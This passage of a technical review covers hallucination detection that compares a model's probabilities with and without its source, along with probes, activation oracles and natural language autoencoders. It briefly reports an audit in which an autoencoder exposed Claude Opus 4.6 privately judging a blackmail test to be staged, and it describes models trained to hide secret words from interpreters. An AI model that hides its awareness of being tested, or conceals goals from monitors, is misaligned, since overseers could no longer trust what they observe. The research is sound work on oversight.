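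During this reasoning, Osaka and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the image from a chosen point onward. When the block began just before the model named the first color it needed, accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points across 96 responses, but it did not fall across 85 responses when they waited until the written reasoning contained enough information for the count. In a harder version, the model also couldn't attend to the image while it read the second question. Accuracy then fell by 29.0 points when the block began before the colors appeared and by 1.4 points when it began afterward.

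A second experiment replaced the stored image information with information from a picture that had a different count. Making the replacement before the model had named the colors moved its answers toward the other picture's count, but making it afterward did not. Supplying the colors in the prompt also made the model robust to losing access to the image, while a text of the same length that listed only the shapes did not.

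These experiments don't prove that writing the colors caused the change, since the model may also have determined its answer by then. They also differ from the contrast because blocking attention keeps any image information the model has already stored in earlier parts of the text, while the contrast removes the image from the whole run. But teacher forcing gives the scorer the same written colors in both conditions, so the final number should also be easy to predict without the image.

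Suppose a model writes that a quarter of an image contains "a blue square, a red triangle and a red square" and then counts one blue object. In this invented example, the probability of "blue" might fall from 0.95 with the image to 0.25 without it, a gap of 1.34 nats. The probability of "1" might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, a gap of 0.01 nats, although the image fully supports the count.

The same pattern could explain part of the decline in dependence over longer answers. Rong and colleagues found that the first third of hallucinated answers contained 49.8% of the total dependence on the inputs, and Favero and colleagues had found a similar decline in captions.

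A gap measured late in the answer can't show whether the earlier description was right, either. If the model had called the blue square green, it would have counted no blue objects, and "0" would have been just as easy to predict without the image. To check the number, a detector would have to find the color words it depends on and measure their gaps.

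## Wrong answers that depend strongly on the input

Flagging answers whose probability changes little when the input is removed can catch only errors that the input didn't cause. But the input can also cause errors. A word in the question may suggest the wrong answer, the model may pick the wrong item from a correct document, or the document may be false. In these cases the input makes the wrong answer more probable, so this method will probably miss it.

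### A misleading word in the question

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, had ties to Warner Bros. Records but not to the act All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, but the correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton had ties to the All-Stars. Both musicians had ties to the record label, and Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associates it more strongly with Clapton.

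This question comes without a document, so a dependence score has to measure the effect of the question itself. In a RAG system, the question stays in the prompt whether or not the source is included, so the same error might show only a small gap in probability and be flagged as unsupported. The method misses the error only when the question counts as part of the input being removed.

Most of the evidence comes from ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions built from Wikipedia profiles for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Given only the two names, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 chose the wrong one 2.5% to 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. With both profiles in the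 prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

Models make many of these errors despite knowing the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact in two separate questions, one for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning answered both correctly for 76% of the items. It still chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those items, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Fame doesn't explain the errors, because every configuration did better on the 61% of questions where the wrong candidate was the more famous one than on the rest.

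Tong and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between associations, which they call keys. Let *k*<sub>r</sub> be the association that leads to the right answer, *k*<sub>w</sub> the one that leads to the wrong answer, and *x* the question. If the model reliably gives the matching answer once it has settled on an association, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

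The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in training, and the second compares how strongly each goes with the words of the question. To test the effect of training, Tong and colleagues taught three small models about 100 fictional people and varied how often each person appeared with a particular institution. More exposure to a person with the institution shifted later answers toward that person in all three models, but the effect was about nine times larger in one model than in another.

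### The size of the effect and its direction

To measure how much a single word matters, Tong and colleagues replaced its embeddings with the model's average embedding, which leaves the prompt's length and the other tokens' positions unchanged. They then recorded how much this changed the difference between the two candidates' mean log-probabilities. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in nats per token.

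| Neutralized words | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All keywords | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| Keywords about education | 0.648 | 0.723 |
| Keywords about occupation | 0.104 | 0.215 |
| Control words of the same length | 0.037 | 0.000 |

Keywords clearly matter, about as much in wrong answers as in right ones. The figures understate the effect of individual words because Tong and colleagues averaged the signed effects before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects partly canceled out.

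The direction of the effects is more informative. In questions the model got wrong, 19.3% of keyword pairs pushed strongly toward different candidates, compared with 13.7% in questions it got right. Tong and colleagues then took 91 wrong answers whose questions contained such a pair and sampled ten new answers under each of several conditions.

| Neutralized words | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
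| None | 37.9% |
| Keyword favoring the wrong candidate | 52.4% |
| Keyword favoring the right candidate | 15.4% |
| Both keywords | 25.9% |
| Random words, matched to the first keyword | 38.0% |

The model did worse with both keywords neutralized than with neither. A method that removes influential words without considering which candidate they favor could therefore turn right answers into wrong ones.

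### A detector that reads how the preference changes

Two of Tong and colleagues' examples suggest that a detector could check whether removing a phrase from the question reverses the model's preference. In one, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by 0.67, but it preferred Hawking by 0.33 without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate". In the other, it correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing the question's most influential phrase, which mentions a Gairdner award, cut that lead to 0.01. The size of the shift alone would be misleading, because it was larger for the correct answer (1.62 against 1.00).

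Their detector looks for this pattern in two stages:

1. It divides the prompt into two-word spans, neutralizes each in turn, and measures the change in preference between the model's answer and an alternative.
2. It deletes the span with the largest effect and repeats the measurements on the shortened prompt.

A trained classifier then combines these changes with the model's internal states to predict whether the original answer was right. The table shows its AUC. DROP contains questions about a passage, often involving arithmetic, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

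| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known to the model | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.739 | 0.720 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| Athletes, musicians and buildings, after training on ScientistQA | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.848 |

The lower scores on all of ScientistQA fit the theory, because removing a misleading word can't reveal a fact the model never learned. Mathematical errors may build up over many steps instead of coming from one word.

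However, only part of this accuracy comes from removing words. On the ScientistQA questions with known facts, a classifier that used only Llama's internal states for the two candidates, with no words removed, reached 0.894. Adding the shifts in those states after each removal raised this to 0.910, and the corresponding gains were 0.018 for Mistral and 0.091 for Qwen. The gains were larger on the new subjects, at 0.042 to 0.202, so removing words seems to help most when the material is unfamiliar to the classifier. The second stage, which is meant to reveal the reversal, added only about 0.02 for each model.

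The detector also needs an alternative answer. ScientistQA and TriviaQA supply a pair of answers that always includes the correct one, but a monitor would rarely have such a pair. For DROP and GSM8K, another language model wrote the alternative. Tong and colleagues also tested a version that measures only how removing each span changes the probability of the model's own answer. This is a conditioning gap with two words of the prompt as the source. Using this version lowered the AUC on the known ScientistQA questions by 0.036 for Llama, 0.086 for Mistral and 0.103 for Qwen. On DROP, the AUC for Qwen fell from 0.907 to 0.728.

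When reliable evidence is available, checking the answer against it works better. Given the scientists' full profiles, MiniCheck scored 0.987 on all of ScientistQA and 0.926 on the questions with known facts by comparing how well the profiles supported each of the two candidates. When it checked only the model's answer, it scored 0.809 and 0.717, so much of the advantage came from having an alternative to compare.

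### Four regimes of hallucination

Tong and colleagues use the same theory to divide wrong answers into four regimes and suggest a kind of detector for each. They assigned each error to a regime by testing separately whether the model knew the fact or could do the calculation, then sampling six new answers to the original question. The last four columns show the share of Llama's errors in each regime.

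| Regime | What goes wrong | Suggested detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model lacks the fact and has no firm preference | Disagreement between samples, or internal states | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | Outside evidence | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the fact, but the prompt favors another answer | Removing words | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
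| Unstable inference | The model knows the fact, but its answer varies between samples | Disagreement between samples, or internal states | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable across columns, because the test of knowledge differed between benchmarks, but some of the scheme's predictions hold. Context distraction accounts for 57% of the errors among the ScientistQA questions with known facts, and the word-removal detector worked better on those questions than on the full set. On GSM8K, two regimes that suit sampling make up 41% of the errors. Combining the word-removal detector with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers, gave an AUC of 0.821 there, compared with 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT alone.

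TriviaQA is an exception to this pattern. Only 11% of its errors count as context distraction and nearly half as wrong knowledge, so removing words should have done poorly, but it scored 0.949, compared with 0.823 for MiniCheck. This is possibly because the wrong candidates came from a prepared set of distractors, and the classifier may have learned to recognize a distractor from the model's internal states, whatever caused the error. The regimes are useful for thinking about which signal an error should leave, but they are not yet a reliable guide to choosing a detector.

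### The wrong item from a correct source

A model can also read a correct source and report the wrong part of it. Karim and colleagues studied this with prompts that assign a value to each of two keys, such as "KEY1 = [apple]" and "KEY2 = [banana]", and then ask for the value of KEY1. A second task gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. With about 50 possible answers, a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Filler text came between the assignments and before the question. In the main tests, this filler repeated the competing value 12 times.

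Karim and colleagues distinguish gating errors, where the model's next token isn't one of the possible values, from binding errors, where it is one of those values but the wrong one. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10.7% of the two-key questions correctly, and 65% of its errors were binding errors. With 512 tokens, it answered almost none correctly, and 98% of its errors were binding errors.

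The repeated competitor seems to have caused most of these wrong answers. When the filler was a single meaningless token repeated 512 times, the model still failed, but 99% of its errors were gating errors. Gemma-2-2B answered 99.5% of the two-key questions correctly at the distance where Qwen mostly failed.

When the model named the wrong value, its activations often still contained the right one. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the correct value, and tested it on Qwen's binding errors. In the two-key task, the probe was right 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512. This shows that the prompt's information had reached the final layer in a usable form. But the probe learned how to find the value from correct labels, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model had selected the right answer and then failed to give it.

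With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. On the three-value task with 2,048 tokens, it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gating, which a reminder of the value doesn't fix. In a more natural task based on notes, at the same distance, restating raised accuracy from 43% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82% to 100% for Gemma-2-9b-it.

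These gains required knowing the right answer in advance, so they are better evidence of what causes the errors than of how to prevent them. Karim and colleagues designed controls that restate something irrelevant or the wrong value, but they report no results for them, so part of the improvement could come from repeating the format.

The experiments did not measure the conditioning gap, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose a medical record gives a patient's previous dose as 20 mg and the current dose as 40 mg, and a model reports the current dose as 20 mg. With the record, "20" has probability 0.60 and "40" has probability 0.35. Without it, both have probability 0.02, so the gap is 3.40 nats for "20" and 2.86 nats for "40". The wrong dose has the larger gap, and contrastive decoding would make it even more likely.

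Removing less of the source could expose the error. If the detector redacts only the current dose, as in the pseudo-prior method, the probability of "20" might rise from 0.60 to 0.90. The gap is then −0.41 nats, because the line that should support the answer was making it less likely. This works only if the detector can identify that line. The leave-one-out drop doesn't require this, but it would probably select the line with the previous dose as the supporting passage. A person who read that line could notice the mistake, but an automatic alarm would register only a large drop.

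### A false source

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the source is wrong. They asked questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions with no context, with a correct passage, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to suggest a plausible wrong answer. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters gave 15 sampled answers per question in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer was right. For most questions, nearly all the answers were right when the models had the correct passage and wrong when they had the misleading one. With no context, the share of right answers varied between these extremes from question to question.

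Some of this is unsurprising, because a model that repeated the false passage was following its prompt. Zhou and colleagues based the prompt on instructions for a commercial RAG system, which tell the model to use only the facts in the sources and to say it doesn't know if the sources are insufficient.

They also measured uncertainty from the *K* largest logits, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>K</sub>, at each token:

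$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

Higher logits give lower uncertainty. In the "Oliver Trump" example, the highest logit was 30.62 without context, for "Joe", and 45.28 with the false sentence, for "Ol", the first part of "Oliver". Calculated from the four highest logits printed for each prompt, the uncertainty falls from 0.038 to 0.029. Raw logits are a questionable measure, because adding the same number to all of them changes the uncertainty but not the probabilities. In this example, though, the probabilities also show that the model was more certain of the false answer than of the one it gave from memory, since "Ol" led the second-highest token by 13.24 logits and "Joe" led by 4.75.

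The gap would be just as misleading. If "Ol" ranked below those four tokens without context, its gap was at least 10 nats, compared with 3.69 for the correctly copied year "1987" in the earlier example.

The same pattern appeared across questions that a model mostly answered correctly without context but mostly got wrong with a misleading passage. For all three models, uncertainty was low or fell further when the answers became wrong. A larger model, gpt-oss-20B, had relatively stable uncertainty in the same test. These results show that low uncertainty doesn't rule out an error caused by a false source. But the comparison leaves out questions that the models still answered correctly after reading the misleading passage, so it doesn't measure how uncertain models are whenever a source conflicts with their memory.

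Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on internal activations to predict unreliable answers, and the probes mostly did better than the models' probabilities. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's AUC on TriviaQA was 0.812 with the best probe and 0.774 with the average log-probability. But that comparison used questions without added context, so it is unknown whether the probes would detect an answer copied from a false passage.

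A grounding check such as Bouke's passes these answers by design, because the false passage supports them. MiniCheck or a model judge would also pass them if that passage were its only evidence, so better grounding detectors will pass them more consistently.

### Which errors need outside evidence

The direction of the probability change can expose a misleading word even without a document, provided the detector has a plausible second answer to compare. For the wrong dose, the record already contains the evidence, so a verifier can find the contradiction by comparing the claim with the record. Removing just the relevant line can also reveal it, by showing whether that line raises or lowers the claim's probability.

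Neither approach can identify a false source. Suppose a model receives the same document in two cases. The document says that a firm opened in 1987, which is true of the firm in the first case but false of the firm in the second, which has the same name. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from the model and the document is also the same. Telling the two cases apart requires information from elsewhere.

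The model's memory provides some of that information, since its answer without the document may disagree with its answer with it. But memory can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that "Joe Biden" was correct when Qwen2.5-7B was trained but had since become outdated. An accurate news report naming the next president would have caused the same kind of disagreement as the sentence about Oliver Trump. RAG systems often exist to supply facts newer than the model's training, so a checker that flagged every disagreement would often flag answers where retrieval had worked as intended. To decide which answer is right, a checker needs a reliable second source, such as an official record of who holds the office.

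## Withholding the input to test detectors and explanations of activations

Some of the detectors in earlier sections are classifiers trained on a model's internal states, and they often beat scores computed from probabilities. But a classifier can separate right answers from wrong ones without using the source. Testing it again with the source removed can reveal this. If the classifier works almost as well, it was mostly relying on something else. The same check can be used on newer tools that describe a model's internal states in words, with the internal states as the source and the description as the answer.

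### Probes that work without the source

In 2026, Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, ran this check on probes trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones in RAG benchmarks. A model processes each finished answer with teacher forcing, and the probe classifies the answer from the model's internal states. Magata and Shimomura gave the model three different inputs:

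- the answer alone
- the question and the answer
- the question, the source and the answer

A probe that detects missing support should do badly when given the answer without the source, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the source supports it.

They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the probe flags. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores the share of answers that are wrong, so the baseline is 0.5 only if half the answers are wrong.

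On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe reached an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. If half the answers were wrong, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only AUPRC would be about 0.88. The question and source together added the remaining fifth, so the probe made some use of them.

When a language model writes the wrong answers for a benchmark, their wording can reveal that they are wrong. Suppose the correct answer, copied from a filing, is "$4.2 million", and a model asked for a plausible error writes "approximately $5 million, reflecting higher operating costs". A probe can learn that long, hedged answers are usually wrong, and never compare either figure with the filing. In an extreme case, Magata and Shimomura gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the source and the correct answer,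 and had it write wrong answers of specified types. On that set, detection using the answer alone worked nearly as well as detection using the full input.

Two controls tested for flaws in the experiment. One shuffled the labels, which left a probe no real pattern to learn. The other replaced the answer with a meaningless hash, so a probe could succeed only if something besides the wording revealed the label. The results indicate that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a simple leak. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA than on PHANTOM. TruthfulQA has short answers written by people and no retrieved source, but it differs from PHANTOM in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that machine-written errors cause the difference.

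The audit shows that the probe's score, though correct, is a poor guide to how well the probe would work in use. In a working system, the same model writes the supported and the unsupported claims, so differences in style may disappear. RAGTruth's errors come from answers that models wrote in the normal way, so this problem should be less severe for detectors tested on it, such as *ReDeEP* (2024) and LUMINA. The conditioning gap also partly avoids the problem, because the effect of odd wording cancels out when it is the same in both conditions.

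### How activation oracles and autoencoders work

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

1. They run the target model on a prompt and save its activations from a layer halfway through.
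2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *r* at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$r' = r + \|r\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about system prompts, classifies texts, and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

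A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. In the design that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, a verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model and first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a model would be processing at the end of a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction *v̂* is close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where *v̄* is the average activation:

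$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|v - \hat{v}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|v - \bar{v}\|^2}$$

The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. The summaries alone scored 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders scored 0.6–0.8.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was artificial. The autoencoder's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check that sentence against the transcript, so its value depends on whether it came from the activation or from the verbalizer's learned tendencies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer information the activation doesn't contain.

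### Answers from the text or from memory

A description of a model's activations can be correct and still reveal nothing about that model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared a question-answering model given Llama 3.1 8B's activations with an ordinary copy of Llama given the original text. Both averaged 64% accuracy. With Ministral 8B, the version with activations scored 61% and the text-only version 68%. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a tool has found anything beyond the input text.

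They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstructed text did about as well as the version with activations on most of the six categories. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this confound text inversion and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, so it can recover those tokens and paraphrase them.

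Text inversion still uses the activation, but answering from memory may not. Li and colleagues also found signs of answering from memory. When the describing model knew facts that the target model didn't, it made up answers from its own knowledge. These answers are like "Berlin" in the earlier example, with the describing model's training in place of the language prior.

### Confabulated descriptions

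Autoencoder descriptions also contain false claims about the text. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 wrongly described it as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

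Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the activation descriptions produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims, compared them with the source text, and judged 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

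The same descriptions were still informative, since a judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, the descriptions became more informative but less accurate and less well written as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but they used Claude models and a different judge.

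Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not. An invented Korean chronicle, for example, still points the reconstructor toward Korean history. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal ones, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its output must have depended heavily on the activations, because the reconstructor had only that output to work from.

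To check claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, and removing false claims that fit the topic did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to judge single claims reliably. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reward so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description. This lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%.

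### Concepts that an oracle leaves out

An oracle can also omit information that the activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a word game in which they hid one of five words, then trained oracles on activations from those copies. The table shows how often the oracles recovered the hidden word from models that were trained only on the word game and would give hints.

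| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The specialists did worst, plausibly because the hidden word left a trace in all their training examples, so the trace never helped predict the right answer and these oracles learned to ignore it. Probes could still identify the word from the oracles' internal states, and other measurements placed the loss in the middle-to-late layers, where the oracles form their answers. All the oracles did worse, and differed less, on models trained to refuse requests about the word.

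This limits what a contrast can show. Suppose a specialist oracle gives "leaf" a probability of 0.01 both with and without the real activations. The zero gap would show that this oracle doesn't use the trace, but the trace could still be in the activations.

### Confidence scores for oracles

If some answers depend on the activations and others don't, a confidence score might separate them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five such scores on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The task was again to name a secret word, this time from 20 possibilities, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The AUC below measures how well each score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Each cell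 gives the lowest and highest values among the four oracles.

| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability among the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.922–0.959 | 0.078–0.131 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.724–0.887 | 0.057–0.177 |
| Probability of the generated answer | 22–43% | 0.666–0.905 | 0.037–0.255 |
| Probability of choosing the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.635–0.813 | 0.069–0.425 |
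| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.404–0.531 | 0.562–0.783 |

The written number is useless. On one oracle it was 100 for nearly every answer. Scoring all 20 candidate words works best, partly because it prevents generic words from being chosen. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and were often "secret" or "password". In 32–48% of those cases, the correct word still had the highest score of the 20. But this method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

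The practical alternative is to check whether samples agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. On their version of the task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the items. Agreement can't show where an answer came from, though, because an oracle strongly biased toward answering "moon" would give that answer consistently whatever activations it received.

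### Real, swapped and missing activations

Several studies vary the activations, but apparently none reports how the probability of a fixed description changes when the real activation is removed or replaced with a random vector or another real activation.

Torrielli and colleagues show that the oracles' answers depend on the activations overall, without running an experiment that withholds them. If an oracle received no activations, its input for a given pair of prompts would be the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. All four oracles did much better than that. This doesn't show which individual answers depend on the activations. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon", and some of the correct "moon" answers may reflect a tendency to give that word.

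They also varied the strength of the injected activations from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal level, and counted an answer as confident if it stayed the same. The AUC was between 0.495 and 0.763. An answer that did not depend on the activation would never change, so it would get the top score. Adding a run at zero strength would expose such answers, but the tests did not include one.

The best numerical evidence on swaps comes from Lek and colleagues. They paired texts that share a topic but differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge then answered a question about the first text using the autoencoder's description of either text. Early in training, the correct answer's log-probability became 1.2–2.4 nats higher with the matching description, making the answer about 3 to 11 times as probable. Swapping the activation therefore changes the description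 enough to affect the judge's answer, even for closely related texts. Yet 78–84% of the claims from these same retrained autoencoders were unsupported or contradicted. The test measures what a reader can learn from a whole description and doesn't show which of its claims depend on the activation.

One test in Bauer and colleagues' benchmark for oracles takes activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that only reconstructed those tokens would give the same answer both times. They report that their training changes significantly improved results on this test, but give no figure in the text. They also once trained a model on the same task with the full preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well. They consider that result too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

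Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closest to measuring the conditioning gap when they decide how strongly to inject activations. They train one verbalizer on correctly paired activations and summaries and another on randomly paired ones, then choose the strength at which the two verbalizers' losses differ most. With random pairs, a verbalizer can learn only what summaries usually look like, so the difference in loss estimates the mutual information between activation and summary. They use this estimate only to choose the injection strength, not to check finished descriptions.

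The missing experiment would keep a finished description fixed and compute its conditioning gap between the real activation and a missing, random or swapped one. The oracle's question or the verbalizer's instructions would stay the same. Researchers could run a simple first version on the models that hide secret words, because the right answers are known. They could score all 20 words with activations from each of the 20 models. Suppose "moon" has probability 0.60 with activations from the moon model and 0.40 with those from the others, while "rock" has 0.12 with its own model's activations and 0.001 with the others. The gap is 0.41 nats for "moon" and 4.79 for "rock", so "rock" would be much better evidence of a hidden word despite its lower probability.

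For full descriptions, researchers would label each claim against the text, as Lek and colleagues did, and compute the gap's AUC for detecting unsupported claims. The probability with the real activation, agreement among samples and the deletion test would be natural baselines. Swapped activations are probably the best degraded input. An oracle is not trained on empty placeholders or random vectors, so these could change its output for reasons unrelated to the missing information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses such swaps for a related tool that ranks a fixed list of concepts.

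The choice of swap would matter as much as it does for documents. Suppose the false claim about the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" has probability 0.20 with the real activation, 0.001 with one from a football report and 0.18 with one from another text on Korean history. The gap is 5.30 nats with the football swap and 0.11 nats with the Korean history swap, so only the related swap would make the claim look suspicious. But the related swap would also produce a small gap for the true claim that the text is about Korean history. A useful detector might therefore need unrelated swaps to check a description's theme and related ones to check its details.

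## Running the contrast as a monitor

In a working system, nobody has labeled the claims in advance, most of them are grounded, and someone has to decide what to do about each flag. A monitor based on the conditioning gap would handle each answer in five steps:

1. It saves the finished answer with the question and the source that the generator received.
2. It splits the answer into claims, which in practice usually means sentences.
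3. It scores the answer in the full and degraded conditions and computes the gap for each sentence.
4. It flags every sentence whose gap is below a threshold.
5. It shows the flag to the reader, escalates the sentence to a person or a stronger checker, or withholds the sentence.

Splitting the answer doesn't require extra runs. Bouke tokenizes the whole answer once, scores it in each condition, and assigns each token to the sentence that contains its first character. A monitor could group tokens by clause in the same way. Rewriting each claim as a separate statement would be riskier, because the scorer would be scoring words that the generator didn't produce.

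### During generation or afterward

The monitor can compare the probabilities with and without the source while the model is writing, as contrastive decoding does, or after the answer is finished. If the same model writes and scores the answer, and the system saved its probabilities during writing, scoring afterward requires only one more pass, without the source.

Waiting until the end may also make errors easier to detect. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a small network to find hallucinated answers from the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each position. The network had an F1 of 0.670 when it read the sequence in both directions and 0.600 when it read only forward. A check in the middle of an answer can only read forward. The detector doesn't compare probabilities with and without the source, so this is only indirect evidence about the gap between them.

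Many systems display text as the model writes it, so a user may read an unsupported sentence before the monitor scores it. Providers handle timing differently in other kinds of monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, generation sometimes pauses for several seconds while classifiers check the output for cyber and biology misuse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes misalignment monitoring for GPT-6 Astra that runs in the background and raises alerts. A grounding monitor could similarly hold a sentence back or correct it later.

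### The cost of each check

Computing the gap takes two passes per answer. Removing each of *K* passages in turn takes *K* more passes, so Bouke's full method needs seven passes for five passages. The table gives Bouke's estimates of the computation per sentence, in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs), with the AUC on RAGTruth. The estimates come from multiplying the number of passes by the tokens processed and the model's size.

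| Method | GFLOPs per sentence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, full context | 717 | 0.831 |
| Full method with perplexity and length, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Model judge, 14 billion parameters | 20,376 | 0.853 |

The small scorer uses about 1/47 as much computation as the judge. This is partly because it scores all the sentences of an answer in the same two passes, while the judge runs once per sentence.

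MiniCheck costs more than the small scorer but is much more accurate, and it outperforms the full method at about one twenty-fifth of the cost. Low cost is therefore a weak reason to choose the contrast where a trained verifier suits the material. A better reason is that the contrast needs no labeled training data, which could help in specialized fields or languages that lack a good verifier. Bouke tested only English, so this advantage is unproven for other languages.

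Most of the full method's extra passes also do little for detection. With the 14-billion-parameter scorer, combining all six measures of the source's effect gave an AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.745 for the gap alone. If compute grows in proportion to model size, the gap alone would take about 4,000 GFLOPs with that scorer, less than a quarter of what the full method would take. The other passes are mainly useful for finding a passage to show the reader.

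### When a provider hides the probabilities

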